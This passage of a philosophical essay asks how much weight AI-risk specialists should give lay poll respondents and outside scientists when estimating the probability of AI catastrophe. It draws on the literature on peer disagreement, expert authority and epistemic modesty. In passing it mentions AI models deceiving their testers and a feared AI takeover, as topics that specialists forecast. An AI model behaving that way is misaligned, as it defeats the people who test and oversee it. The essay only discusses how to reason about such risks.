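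Lay people and specialists clearly don't have the same evidence. A specialist has usually read years of argument about how AI systems might come to pursue goals their makers didn't intend, along with results from tests of actual systems. A respondent to YouGov's 2025 poll saw only a list of possible causes. But some lay people have relevant knowledge that plenty of specialists lack. A nurse knows how hospitals cope when a computer system fails, and a retired civil servant knows how quickly a government can act when frightened. Both kinds of knowledge help in judging how much harm an AI system that went wrong would do.

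The respondent has also spent far less time on the question, and may have made up an answer on the spot. But time alone is weak evidence of expertise, since people can also spend decades studying astrology. Time spent on a question helps when people find out whether they were right and correct themselves. Specialists get this feedback when they predict how a new model will behave, but not when they predict extinction.

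Specialists understand AI systems far better than lay people do, but it is much less certain that they are better at judging the probability of an unprecedented event. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues from empirical studies that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts are prone to much the same biases. This seems too strong as a claim about all experts, because weather forecasters know more about tomorrow's rain than their viewers do. It is more plausible for fields in which experts seldom learn whether they were right, and forecasting human extinction is an extreme example.

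Lay people may even be less biased than specialists. A specialist's income, friendships and sense of purpose can all depend on the danger being real. Lay people have less at stake in the answer, although party loyalty seems to affect their responses.

The respondent is not a peer under Kelly's 2006 definition, which requires peers to match in evidence and ability. Elga's definition requires only that the two be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagree, so one person's ignorance could in principle balance the other's bias. I doubt that a typical specialist and a typical respondent are equally likely to be mistaken, but the specialist can't rule it out just by showing that they have read more.

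Someone who isn't a peer can still have an opinion worth hearing. Christensen imagines that you and a friend have polled separate samples of the same population and reached conflicting results. If her sample was a little smaller than yours, you have some reason to prefer your own result, but you should still move substantially towards hers. Elga similarly extends his view, so that you defer to people in proportion to how likely you thought beforehand that they would be right if the two of you disagreed. As a rough illustration, if a specialist who estimates the risk at 25% gave one fifth of the total weight to a respondent who estimates it at 1%, the specialist would move to about 20%. If the respondent got one fiftieth of the weight, the specialist would move only to about 24.5%.

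Christensen allows an exception for people who have good reason to think they are in a highly privileged position, with both much better evidence and a much better ability to respond to it. Specialists have a strong claim to better evidence but, for the reasons Mizrahi gives, a weaker claim to respond to it better. Giving a lay person's answer even a small weight assumes that the answer has some connection with the truth. The answer of a neighbour who tells everyone that their knee is fine has no such connection. Even if each answer deserves only a small weight, large numbers of respondents might make up for their low individual reliability.

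### Authority that replaces lay judgment

Lay opinion would count for much less on Linda Zagzebski's account. She holds that an authority's judgment replaces your own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them, a view that *Preemptive Authority* (Grundmann 2021) sets out and defends in a modified form. On this view, if your doctor says that a mole is harmless, you should rely only on her judgment and not adjust it because the mole looks nasty to you.

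Grundmann explains how one reason can stop another from counting. If some widgets look red and a trustworthy colleague then tells you that they are under a red light, you can no longer use how they look as evidence of their colour, though they may still be red. On this view, expert testimony similarly stops your own reasons from counting, and it also gives you a reason to believe what the expert says. The case for this is strongest when the expert has already considered everything you know. Your feeling about the mole would then improve on her judgment only if it tended to be right when she was wrong, and you have no reason to think that it does.

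If specialists had this sort of authority over the probability of AI catastrophe, lay people would have nothing to add that specialists hadn't already used, which would undermine premise 3 of the argument for lowering specialists' estimates. Grundmann argues in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* that it is a mistake to treat every rational person's judgment as relevant evidence. But this objection to premise 3 works only if specialists have already taken account of what other people know, and the examples of the nurse and the civil servant are a reason to doubt that they have.

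Many philosophers prefer to treat an expert's opinion as a strong reason to be added to your own. One of them, Jennifer Lackey, objects that Zagzebski's view leaves people defenceless when an authority says something outrageous. In one of Lackey's examples, a trusted pastor says that women are morally inferior to men. In one of Zagzebski's own, a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. If the doctor's word has replaced all the patient's own reasons, the patient has none left for objecting.

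Grundmann answers that an expert's judgment replaces only the reasons you have within the expert's field, and you keep any others. You can reject a prescription for more than one pill a second, day and night, because you need no medical knowledge to see that nobody could swallow that many. But if your only objection comes from your amateur grasp of the subject, you should defer to the expert, however ridiculous the claim sounds.

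He thinks this drawback is worth accepting because outrageous claims are sometimes true. He calls a claim outrageous when it gives a particular person a strong impression that it is false, and such impressions can mislead. For example, if a rope were tied tightly around the equator, and you added 12 metres to it and lifted it evenly all the way round, it would sit 1.9 metres above the ground. Most people guess almost nothing, but adding 12 metres to any circle's circumference adds 12 divided by 2π, or about 1.9 metres, to its radius.

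### Whether common sense can check a forecast of extinction

A forecast of human extinction sounds outrageous to some people but, judging by the autumn 2026 polls, no longer to most Americans. That matters on Grundmann's definition, because a claim is outrageous only to a particular person at a particular time, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is true. To judge that, it would help to have a check like the one that rules out the $450 answer, which anybody can make and which is more reliable than the reasoning it overrules.

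One candidate is that humanity has survived so far. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, the chance of lasting this long would be less than one in a trillion. If we set aside the complication that only survivors can make this calculation, our survival is an excellent reason to reject high estimates of the risk of extinction from asteroids or volcanoes. But none of those centuries contained an AI system more capable than people, so the record puts no similar limit on the danger from one.

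A lay person could also argue that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. This is a good reason from outside the field, so Grundmann's view would let a lay person use it. It supports starting from a low probability. But it doesn't rule out a high estimate in the way that the total on a bill rules out a larger share for any one person, because the failed predictions rested on very different grounds from those for AI risk, many of them religious. Specialists have also heard this argument, and some will already have allowed for it.

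A third suggestion is that people could switch a dangerous system off, but whether they could is part of what the two sides disagree about. Christiano fears a takeover that people would have almost no chance of stopping. He may be wrong to think it likely, but showing that takes an argument about how companies and armies will use AI, and we learn little about that from being able to switch off a laptop.

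Common sense therefore gives reasons for starting low, but nothing in it rules out a figure of 25% as quickly as the bill rules out $450. Specialists can't dismiss the public that quickly either. Christensen describes a diner who has worked out the bill on paper, checked it with a calculator and got $43 every time. If a friend still insists on $45 after claiming to have checked just as carefully, the diner can reasonably suspect that she is joking or unwell, because honest disagreement hardly ever happens with a method that reliable. Nobody has such a method for estimating the chance of extinction, as the spread of the specialists' own answers shows.

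### Who is an expert on something that has not happened

Specialists may not be experts on the probability of catastrophe. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people do, and who can use that knowledge to answer new questions correctly. An expert must also know a substantial amount, so being slightly less wrong than everyone else is not enough.

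Specialists meet this standard for many questions about present AI systems, such as how developers train them and how they behave in tests, but the question of extinction is different. Grundmann points out that an astronomer can predict a comet's return far better than the rest of us but is no better at seeing it once it is in the sky. Expertise is specific to methods as well as subjects. Knowing how to find deceptive behaviour in a model is a different skill from estimating the chance that such behaviour in a future model leads to everyone's death.

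Goldman mainly considers a novice choosing between two experts who contradict each other. He compares the novice to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was there and has good eyesight. He suggests five things the novice can look at: how well each expert argues, whether other experts agree, what qualified assessors think of each expert (credentials included), what interests or biases each has, and how often each has been right before.

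A novice who doesn't follow the technical details of a debate can still learn something from whether one side answers the other's objections or keeps changing the subject. But judging a debate this way also favors quick, fluent speakers, and specialists who have rehearsed the same debate for years will tend to sound better than a critic who is new to it.

Most people who work on AI risk think the danger is serious, but superforecasters gave a lower median estimate in the 2022 tournament. How much experts agree therefore depends on whom you count. Choosing whom to count requires a view about who the experts are, so agreement alone can't settle the matter.

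Credentials are hard to use for a similar reason. Hinton's work on neural networks shows that he understands them, but not that he can judge the risk of human extinction. No qualification exists for that, and nobody has the standing to award one. Interests are no easier to use, because people inside AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down.

Goldman finds track records the most promising test. A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. But if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. A forecast that runs to 2100 also can't fail before then, and even survival wouldn't refute someone who had said 25%. People can score predictions about earlier developments, such as how quickly AI improves or whether models learn to deceive the people testing them. Success with these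 would make a specialist more credible, though it wouldn't directly test their judgment about extinction.

The kind of authority Zagzebski describes therefore suits some of the specialists' claims much better than others. If they report that a model tried to mislead its testers, a lay person has little reason to second-guess them. But their estimates of the probability of human extinction also depend on politics, war and how institutions behave under pressure, and other people may know as much or more about those subjects.

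### People who disagree about everything nearby

Specialists may have one more reason not to regard sceptics as peers. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also argued about whether human beings have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these things. So even setting aside her reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to be wrong about it. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion, however clever and well informed Beth is, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to split the difference.

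People who disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction often also disagree about how soon AI will outperform humans at most work, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, and whether governments would intervene in time. A specialist who thinks a sceptic is wrong about all of these will not expect the sceptic to be right about extinction, and the sceptic can reason the same way about the specialist.

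This seems to license dogmatism, since each side can discount the other because of its mistakes on connected questions and listen only to people who already agree. Elga replies that everyone should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind. His rule covers only how far the disagreement itself should move you once you have heard the arguments, or when you don't know what they are. He adds that real people don't divide so neatly into opposing sides. Most of us have friends who share much of our outlook but differ on a few points, and he thinks we should defer to them far more than we do.

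Ann might instead treat the whole cluster of questions as one disagreement and ask how reliable Beth is about all of it. Elga says that Ann would then have to set aside so much of her moral outlook that she would have no definite opinion of Beth left. Christensen doubts this, because Ann would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks that the pressure to compromise weakens gradually as a disagreement spreads, because fewer undisputed beliefs remain by which to judge the other person.

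To explain why the reason to compromise should weaken at all, Christensen describes a stranger in a foil hat who says that Elvis appeared in his waffle and told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. The stranger rejects so many of your beliefs that you have almost no neutral evidence that you are the better thinker. If you had to compromise with everyone unless you could prove you were the better thinker, you would have to compromise with him. Christensen proposes instead that you should compromise to the extent that you have good independent reason to think the other person is as reliable as you are. You have no such reason with the stranger, but you have plenty with an economist or engineer who has a good record in other work and agrees with specialists about nearly everything except AI.

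A long run of disagreements can also be a reason to doubt yourself. In another of Christensen's examples, 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1% are almost always wrong. If your almanac and a stranger's disagree about a single fact, you should lose a lot of confidence in yours. If they disagree about 17 unrelated facts, one of the two is almost certainly from the bad 1%. You can go back to trusting yours only if you have independent reason to think it reliable, such as knowing it came from a good publisher.

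Specialists and sceptics should be slower than the almanac owner to conclude that the other side is hopeless. The 17 facts were unrelated, but the questions about AI are connected, so one early mistake about how fast AI will improve could cause many disagreements. Either side could have made that mistake. A specialist who blames the sceptics needs separate grounds for trusting specialists, and those grounds are weaker if people entered the field because they already agreed with its conclusions.

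Ann's reason for discounting Beth's view hardly applies to most poll respondents, who have no settled views on the connected questions. They fall short of being the specialists' peers mainly because they have seen little evidence and spent little time on AI risk. Ann's reason applies more to informed outsiders, who have examined the arguments about AI risk without making it their work. But Elga accepts that if Ann and Beth shared most of their outlook and differed only over abortion and a few closely linked issues, Beth might well be a peer or close to one, and Ann would have to give her view significant weight. An outsider who shares a specialist's standards of evidence and much of the specialist's picture of the technology is in a similar position. If that outsider studies the arguments and arrives at 1%, the specialist needs a reason for staying at 25% that doesn't come from the disputed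 arguments.

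## Common sense and epistemic modesty

Most of the philosophers' examples involve two people who have worked on the same question. A specialist's position is more complicated, because thousands of capable people would find a 25% chance of catastrophe surprising, but few of them have examined the arguments for it. Many specialists belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, or to the overlapping rationalist community, whose members try to reason better. Both groups have debated for years how far someone with unusual views should defer to everyone else.

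### Starting from elite common sense

In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead recommends first finding out what trustworthy people believe about a question, then identifying the information and analysis you can add. The last step is to ask what those people would conclude if they had your information and were trying to be accurate, and to adopt a similar view.

He counts people as trustworthy if they show signs of good judgment that many others would accept, such as academic or business success, or success in competitive work that rewards accurate predictions. His rough guide is the top 10% of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent. Picking the people who most impress you would defeat the purpose, because they probably share your blind spots. A specialist who consulted only the cleverest people they knew would often be consulting other specialists.

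Beckstead calls the combined outlook of these people elite common sense. He uses it both as a prior, the view you start from before you add your own evidence, and to determine how far that evidence should move you. Suppose a claim has odds of 1 to 100 according to elite common sense, and you find evidence to which you give a likelihood ratio of 100. The odds are now even by your own standards. But if trustworthy people would put the ratio at only 10, the odds should be 1 to 10, a credence of about 9%.

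This is different from adopting what elites now say. A survey like the World Economic Forum's helps only with the first step, because its respondents mostly lack the specialists' evidence. You may disagree with nearly all of them if you have good reason to think they would agree with you once they had that evidence.

When most of them have never studied a risk, the first step reveals little more than their general attitudes, such as a suspicion of people who predict disaster. The result then depends almost entirely on the third step, predicting how other people would react. Specialists are likely to err in their own favour here, because people who find an argument convincing tend to expect others to agree. Beckstead's safeguard is to try to convince a broad range of impressive people.

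Winning arguments with sceptics is weak evidence that specialists are right about AI risk. The world's smartest creationist would easily win a debate against an ordinary high-school student who believed in evolution, but the student should hardly change their mind, because other people could win just as easily for evolution. Specialists who regularly out-argue sceptics may be in the creationist's position. It is much better evidence if sceptics from many backgrounds change their minds after careful thought.

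Beckstead also gives more weight to people's conclusions than to their reasons. Villagers in Java used to treat children with night blindness by dripping juice from a roasted lamb's liver into their eyes and then feeding them the liver. The villagers thought the drops were the cure, but the children needed vitamin A, and liver is rich in it. An engineer who gives a poor reason for doubting that AI will take over might likewise be right. But a treatment that works can spread because children recover, whatever the reason villagers think it works. No comparable process improves people's hunches about extinction, so the engineer's doubt deserves less trust than a long-used remedy.

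People who follow elite common sense can give specialists more weight than ordinary citizens. Elites defer to physicists about physics, give partial weight to economists and psychologists, and give less to philosophers. Forecasters of extinction should probably get about as much weight as philosophers, because they lack a track record. Beckstead suspected that elites who knew more about the rationalist and effective altruism communities would take them more seriously, but not seriously enough to justify high confidence in many of their more unusual views.

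### What the first readers objected to

Wei Dai, commenting on Beckstead's post, doubted that people can find out what the best-informed think. His example was BD+, a copy-protection system that the companies behind Blu-ray discs had bought for several million dollars. One analyst expected it to withstand attack for ten years, but someone broke it a month after the first protected discs came out. Dai believed that most cryptographers privately thought such systems hopeless, but that the consultants the companies asked had no incentive to say so.

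Beckstead replied that the executives had lacked the opinions of the relevant experts, which is different from lacking elite common sense. A broad group of sensible people could still have advised them, though the advice might have been bad, and Beckstead never claimed that elite common sense is always right. Dai pointed out that such a group would probably have told the executives to hire consultants, which they had already done. Dai suggested asking whether the consultants would have reported anything different if the system had been easy to break. If not, their reassurance was no evidence that the system was secure, however eminent they were. Anyone who asks an AI company's staff about extinction should likewise ask whether the staff would have given the same answer, alarming or calm, if the risk were different.

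Another commenter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for years, worried that people would choose their elite after seeing which group gave the answer they wanted. For example, someone could seek opinions on the arguments about AI only from physicists who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. People could disagree about whether this selects clear thinkers or gullible physicists. Beckstead said it would break his rules, because people should choose their signs of good judgment in advance, and accepting many worlds isn't a generally recognised one.

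The example of quantum mechanics also showed how much disagreement the method allows. Beckstead started from a poll of 33 physicists at a conference, 18% of whom favoured many worlds. He thought the arguments, together with the opinions of people who impressed him, might multiply the odds by 5 to 30, and he ended up with a probability between 50% and 85%. He wasn't sure that his framework allowed such a large change. Yudkowsky, who was more than 99% confident that single-world theories were wrong, said that if it did, he had little objection to what Beckstead was doing in practice. Someone following the method could therefore start from the view of elites who thought AI catastrophe improbable and still reach a high estimate, as long as those elites would accept the evidence for raising it.

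Yudkowsky drew a more worrying lesson from the physicists. He argued that if the most respected scientists in the world could mishandle a question that needed some philosophy and carried no penalty for error, leading AI researchers would do no better with the dangers of AI. Beckstead answered that little depends on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, and that people might think harder about a question if the fate of the world depended on it. That is reasonable, but his own essay weakens it, because he expects people to aim for accuracy when mistakes will soon hurt them, and much less when the consequences are far away. A commenter noted that this makes the framework least reliable for long-run policy, and Beckstead accepted that the point had some force.

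The objection closest to the AI case came from a commenter who asked what to do when respected people giggle at a claim and won't discuss it. Beckstead took the giggling as a sign that thinking carefully about the claim wouldn't serve those people's present concerns. They might not care about the outcome, might see nothing they could do about it, or might doubt that more thought would settle anything. A scientist could laugh at a question about AI and extinction for any of these reasons without having judged the probability low.

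### One vote among many

Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), goes much further. He argues that your conviction should count for no more than that of any other epistemic peer. If nine peers have also examined a question, your view gets a tenth of the weight, or less if some of them are better judges than you.

His main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed every relevant feature of one tree. Adam is 80% confident that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees but knows that they are peers, should say 60%. Over 10,000 trees, Oliver's method would be more accurate than always siding with Adam or always with Beatrice. Adam knows everything Oliver knows, so he should say 60% too. He can't object that this ignores what he noticed about the leaves, because his 80% already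 includes it, and giving the leaves extra weight would count them twice.

Adding more peers helps further. In Lewis's simple model, people's errors are independent and centred on the truth, so the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Averaging ten guesses cuts the typical error to about a third, and averaging 100 cuts it to a tenth. This is the most a crowd could contribute, because errors aren't independent among specialists who have read the same essays or voters who have watched the same news.

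Lewis expects readers to reply that the experts on some subject are biased. Even if they are, he says, you still have to show that your judgment is better. You may have the same bias, or the experts may know so much more that they are still more likely to be right. If you do discredit them, other thoughtful people who have studied the subject may take their place as the group to defer to. He is just as suspicious of supposedly decisive arguments that the experts already know and reject. This should equally trouble a specialist who thinks one argument settles the matter against sceptical AI researchers and a newcomer who thinks one obvious objection refutes the specialists.

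His method is hard to apply when it is unclear who the experts are. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said that it was coming. To know whom to trust, you had to understand that the question was about physics. Choosing the experts on AI extinction raises the same problem. Lewis admits that modesty loses much of its advantage in such cases. He suggests checking whether members of one group change their minds after talking to the other, and what third parties conclude after hearing both.

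The blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017) points out that if you lower your confidence because your reasoning might be flawed, the reasoning behind that adjustment might be flawed too. If you keep adjusting, you end up believing very little. Such doubt would make a specialist less sure of a 20% estimate without giving any reason to lower it.

In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust defends the milder position that modesty about one's own standards of reasoning is permissible in some groups whose members work together, such as juries. A specialist could accept that without agreeing to count as one vote among many.

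### The credence you reason to and the credence you end with

Lewis distinguishes your credence "by my lights", which your own reasoning supports, from your credence "all things considered", which also allows for what other people think. People often confuse the two. Adam's credence is 80% by his own lights and 60% all things considered, and he can report both without contradicting himself.

If people publish only the estimates they reach after adjusting for others' views, anyone who combines those estimates will count some opinions more than once. Suppose Beatrice averages her 40% with Adam's 80% and announces 60%. Charlie, whose own reasoning also gives 40%, then averages his figure with the two published ones and gets 60%. The average of their three independent estimates is about 53%, but Charlie's figure is higher because it gives Adam's estimate half the weight instead of a third.

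The error can be far larger in a field with a few prominent figures. Suppose that ten specialists' own reasoning supports 5% and a famous colleague's supports 50%. If each of the ten moves halfway towards the colleague, they will report 27.5% in a survey. The average of the eleven answers will then be about 30%, although the average based on each person's own reasoning is about 9%. Readers would see broad agreement that the risk is high, even though ten of the eleven had worked out that it was low.

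Double counting can also push the figure down. A specialist whose own reasoning supports 40% might already have come down to 25% because so many sensible people are unworried. A reader who lowers the 25% for the same reason corrects twice for one disagreement. To avoid this, the reader needs to know whether a published estimate already accounts for outsiders' doubts, which is impossible to tell from a survey that asks only for a probability. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* rarely saw anyone outside the two communities try to separate the credence their own reasoning supports from the one they hold after considering other people's views, so elite and public opinion presumably mix the two as well.

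Lewis therefore thinks that the first credence is usually the more useful one to publish and that the second is mostly for private use. Keeping them apart also protects research, because if everyone always deferred, nobody would find the experts' mistakes. A scientist can spend years on a theory that their own reasoning favours while accepting that it is probably wrong, because the field gains from having someone check.

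### When an outsider can beat the consensus

Yudkowsky's full reply to this way of thinking is *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which argues that how far to trust a consensus depends on the incentives of the people behind it. Investors should not expect to outguess a large company's share price, because anyone who spots a mistake can profit by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price. But a central bank's officials may lose nothing by keeping a bad policy, and an outsider who sees the mistake cannot profit by fixing it, so the mistake can last for years.

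The book's first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, uses the Bank of Japan as an example. Yudkowsky says that before Shinzo Abe became prime minister, the bank's policy cost the country trillions of dollars in growth, and that he could see this without being an economist. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* disputes the example. If the bank never carried out the policy that Yudkowsky favoured, events have not tested his judgment.

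He also thinks modesty leads people to judge themselves by classes that are too broad. Most people who have believed themselves far more intelligent than any human were psychiatric patients. A machine that really was that intelligent would have to conclude that it was a patient too if it considered only this fact. It should use everything it knows, including that engineers built it. By the same reasoning, specialists shouldn't judge themselves only as members of the class of people who have predicted the end of the world.

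The obvious reply is that every crank can list details that make their own case special. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that no rule of reasoning can stop a determined person from misusing it, just as no programming language can stop people from writing bad programs. He also accuses modest people of applying their rule selectively, since most of them don't move towards belief in God even though most of humanity believes. Lewis does apply his rule to this question, and arrives at a 10% credence that God exists. But to get a figure that low, he has to discount most believers because they copied their belief from others, and philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field. These corrections are sensible, but they involve the kind of personal judgment that strong modesty was supposed to minimize.

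*Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* sums up the book's advice as thinking case by case about whether experts could have missed a good idea, and calls that fairly obvious. Lewis could agree that experts sometimes fail in the way Yudkowsky describes, but he doubts that outsiders can tell when. The people best known for correctly defying the experts seem to him to do better than chance but to be wrong more often than right, like investors who back many failures and a few great successes. Yudkowsky himself warns in *Living in an Inadequate World* that some readers will find one bad incentive in any institution and conclude that they can do better. He advises them to build an explicit theory of how the field works before they trust that conclusion.

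On AI extinction, Yudkowsky's account gives specialists good reason to distrust the consensus but less reason to trust themselves. A scientist who wrongly dismisses the risk will probably not suffer professionally for it, and neither will a specialist who exaggerates it. Since both groups have weak incentives to be accurate, a specialist who cites the scientists' poor incentives still has to answer Lewis's question about why specialists are better judges of the risk.

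### A specialist at 20%

Suppose a specialist's own reasoning supports a 20% chance of AI catastrophe this century, and the specialist then learns that most senior scientists have never considered the question.

Beckstead's method gives the specialist no current opinion to start from, so the specialist has to ask what the scientists would think after studying the evidence. One of his readers described a test for an economic policy on which elites had no view. You tell a representative sample of them the argument, and if the great majority quickly become confident in its conclusion, you do too. Beckstead agreed that this was the right procedure. The reader had imagined knowing of no opposing arguments, but a specialist knows plenty and would have to present them as well. Until someone runs the test, the specialist must guess the result. A specialist whose own estimate is 20%, and to whom the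 scientists seem equally likely to settle near 15% or near 3%, should drop to about 9%. The drop comes entirely from that guess, so a specialist who expected the scientists to settle at 20% would not move.

Lewis does not count the views of people who have never formed one, so the obvious peers are other specialists. If most of them say 25%, strict modesty would require raising the estimate. He would resist that if specialists, like philosophers of religion, tend to enter the field already believing its main claim. When he has no suitable peers, he imagines some and asks whether many people at least as reasonable as he is would agree with him if they looked into the question. He did this with his own estimate of how much good a doctor does over a career, and became less confident in it. A specialist who did the same would make much the same guess as under Beckstead's method.

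Yudkowsky would want to know why the scientists hadn't looked into AI risk. If careers in chemistry or medicine don't reward thinking about AI, most chemists and doctors would have ignored the question whether or not the danger was real. Their silence might be 90% as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, which would lower the specialist's estimate from 20% to about 18%. If scientists usually notice serious dangers outside their own fields, that figure might be 50%, and the estimate would fall to about 11%. The specialist would need evidence about how scientists have behaved in earlier cases to choose between 90% and 50%. The scientists' neglect of AI risk also doesn't support the 20% estimate, because scientists ignore plenty of bad ideas.

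The three approaches differ more if the scientists study the arguments carefully and settle on 1%. Beckstead would have the specialist move most of the way towards 1%. Lewis would count each careful scientist as at least one vote, and there are many more scientists than specialists. Yudkowsky would let the specialist stay near 20%, but only if the specialist could explain specifically what the scientists had got wrong and why they were likely to get it wrong.

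After the public warnings of 2026, few senior scientists can be wholly unaware of the question of AI risk. Many have probably read a headline, thought the idea far-fetched and gone back to work. That reaction is more informative than silence but much less informative than a considered judgment. It should change a specialist's estimate only if the scientists would probably have reacted differently had the danger been real.

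## When another person's opinion is evidence

Poll respondents have to meet the same condition as senior scientists. According to premise 3, the public's judgment carries information that specialists haven't used. That can be true only if people would probably have ranked AI differently had the danger been real. To work out how much the ranking should change their estimate, specialists can use Bayes' rule in the odds form that the knee patient used. They need two probabilities: how likely the public was to rank AI low if a catastrophe is coming, and how likely if none is.

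### How far a low ranking can move a specialist

Suppose a specialist thinks the probability of AI catastrophe is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The probabilities in the first two rows below are illustrative, because no poll can provide them.

| | Public barely responds to the danger | Public responds strongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a low ranking if catastrophe is coming | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability of a low ranking if it isn't | 0.9 | 0.9 |
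| Likelihood ratio of a low ranking | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Credence after a low ranking | 9.0% | 3.6% |
| Credence after a high ranking | 18% | 44% |

If the public's ranking barely depends on how dangerous AI is, people would probably have ranked it low either way, and the specialist's credence falls by only one percentage point. If the ranking depends strongly on the danger, people would usually have ranked AI higher had the danger been real, so a low ranking cuts the credence by almost two thirds. In both columns, the public ranks AI low 90% of the time if the world is safe, so the results differ only because of how people would have answered if a catastrophe were coming.

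The bottom row follows from the same inputs. If the public had a 0.3 probability of ranking AI low in the dangerous world, it had a 0.7 probability of ranking it high, against 0.1 in the safe world, for a likelihood ratio of seven. Anyone who would lower their estimate from 10% to 3.6% because the public is calm must also be willing to raise it to 44% if the public is alarmed. Few people who cite public calm against the specialists would agree to that, and those who wouldn't don't really think the public is so sensitive to the danger.

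The polls suggest that people's answers would be similar whether or not AI is dangerous, which would make them weak evidence. The share of respondents choosing AI in YouGov's British surveys more than doubled after ChatGPT and a public statement about extinction, so people do react to events. But a popular chatbot and some worried experts could also have existed if AI were safe. AI's rank also depends on what else is on the list. Nuclear weapons are just as frightening if AI is dangerous, and they would probably keep AI out of first place even then.

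Someone who prefers the second column could say that there would be warnings before a technology caused a catastrophe, such as accidents and near misses, and that people notice accidents. That is a fair reason to expect some public response, but the warnings would have to come early enough to affect a 2025 poll and be plain enough to reach people who don't follow AI, and specialists would have seen them first.

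### When the specialist has already seen the evidence

Suppose that such warnings are the only way the danger could affect public opinion. As an illustration, say that clear warnings appear before the poll with probability 0.6 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.2 if it isn't. The public then ranks AI low with probability 0.7 if there have been warnings and 0.95 if there haven't. These inputs produce the 0.8 and 0.9 in the first column of the table:

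(0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.95) = 0.8

(0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.95) = 0.9

But a specialist doesn't need a poll to find out whether there have been warnings. A specialist who sees that there have been none should multiply the odds of catastrophe by 0.4/0.8, or one half, which lowers a 10% estimate to about 5%. The poll should not change the estimate further, because without warnings the public was 95% likely to rank AI low whether or not catastrophe is coming, which makes the likelihood ratio of the ranking 1. A specialist who lowered the estimate again because of the poll would be counting the missing warnings twice.

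Philosophers say that in such a case one piece of evidence screens off another. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) gives an example from the 2008 American presidential election. A voter from Massachusetts was much more likely than one from Alabama to have chosen Barack Obama. But among voters who supported abortion rights, Obama won by a little under two to one in both states. So once you know that a voter supported abortion rights, learning which of the two states they came from doesn't help you predict their vote.

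If specialists already have all the evidence the public reasons from, the public's verdict may be as redundant as the voter's home state. Whether it is depends on a disputed claim about reasoning. An onlooker who has both someone's evidence and their verdict can't simply add the two together, because the verdict came from the evidence. The verdict may make the evidence redundant, or the reverse. Weatherson thinks Elga's equal weight view needs the verdict to make the evidence redundant. Otherwise, someone who had read the evidence correctly could use it to break the tie with a peer who had misread it.

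Weatherson rejects the idea that verdicts replace evidence, because it leads to a regress. If your verdict replaces your evidence, you have to judge the question again with only that verdict to go on. The new verdict then replaces the old one, and so on, until you have no evidence left. One could try to stop the regress by requiring that a rational verdict stay the same once you learn that you have reached it. Weatherson replies with the example of a baseball fan who knows he is slightly overconfident. When the fan is 75% sure that a team will win, someone who knows only that should be 73% sure. But if the fan adopts 73%, he has to correct that to about 71%, and so on towards 50%. The only verdicts he could keep are 0%, 50% and 100%, which is absurd if he knows that the home team is much stronger and that stronger teams usually win.

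Weatherson (2019) concludes in *Normative Externalism* that once we know the reasons behind a judgment, the judgment itself adds no further evidence. People who disagree should pool their reasons and work out what the combined reasons support, instead of averaging their verdicts. For AI, specialists would ask lay people why they aren't worried and, after taking those reasons into account, ignore how many people hold that view.

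The usual reply is that another person's opinion can reveal a mistake in your reasoning, even when you learn nothing new about the subject from it. Christensen describes a doctor who has diagnosed a patient and prescribed a drug. A nurse then points out that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The nurse hasn't said anything about the patient, but Christensen thinks the doctor should become less confident in the diagnosis until there is time to check it. Disagreement from a sensible person could also give a specialist reason to be less confident.

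Weatherson answers that the doctor should recheck because doctors have a duty to be careful, which doesn't require them to be any less confident. He imagines another doctor, Helen, who has been on duty for 12 hours, when doctors are typically too cautious. She thinks a patient probably needs a drug, but there is a realistic chance it would do harm, and further tests would settle the matter. If facts about her own reliability should set her confidence, she should become surer of her diagnosis and skip the tests, which Weatherson thinks would be terrible medicine.

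His example shows that Helen should order the tests, but not that her confidence should stay the same. She could become a little more confident and still want the tests, because waiting causes the patient some discomfort and the wrong drug could do much more harm. Weatherson's view is also most convincing where the evidence is easy to interpret. In one of his cases, two people know that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit, and one of them insists that it holds five pieces of fruit. The other can safely ignore this. Specialists have no evidence about extinction that settles the question so directly, so it is much harder for them to dismiss the possibility that they have misread it.

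Disagreement is evidence of a mistake only if people are more likely to disagree when there is a mistake than when there isn't. Most poll respondents have never seen the specialists' reasoning, so they would give the same answers whether or not a specialist had made a mistake in one step of an argument about how training shapes an AI system's goals. Their answers could still help expose a broader fault, such as a weakness for dramatic conclusions, if ordinary people are reliably less prone to it. An engineer who has read the argument and rejects it is much more likely than a poll respondent to have found a particular error.

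### What lay people might know

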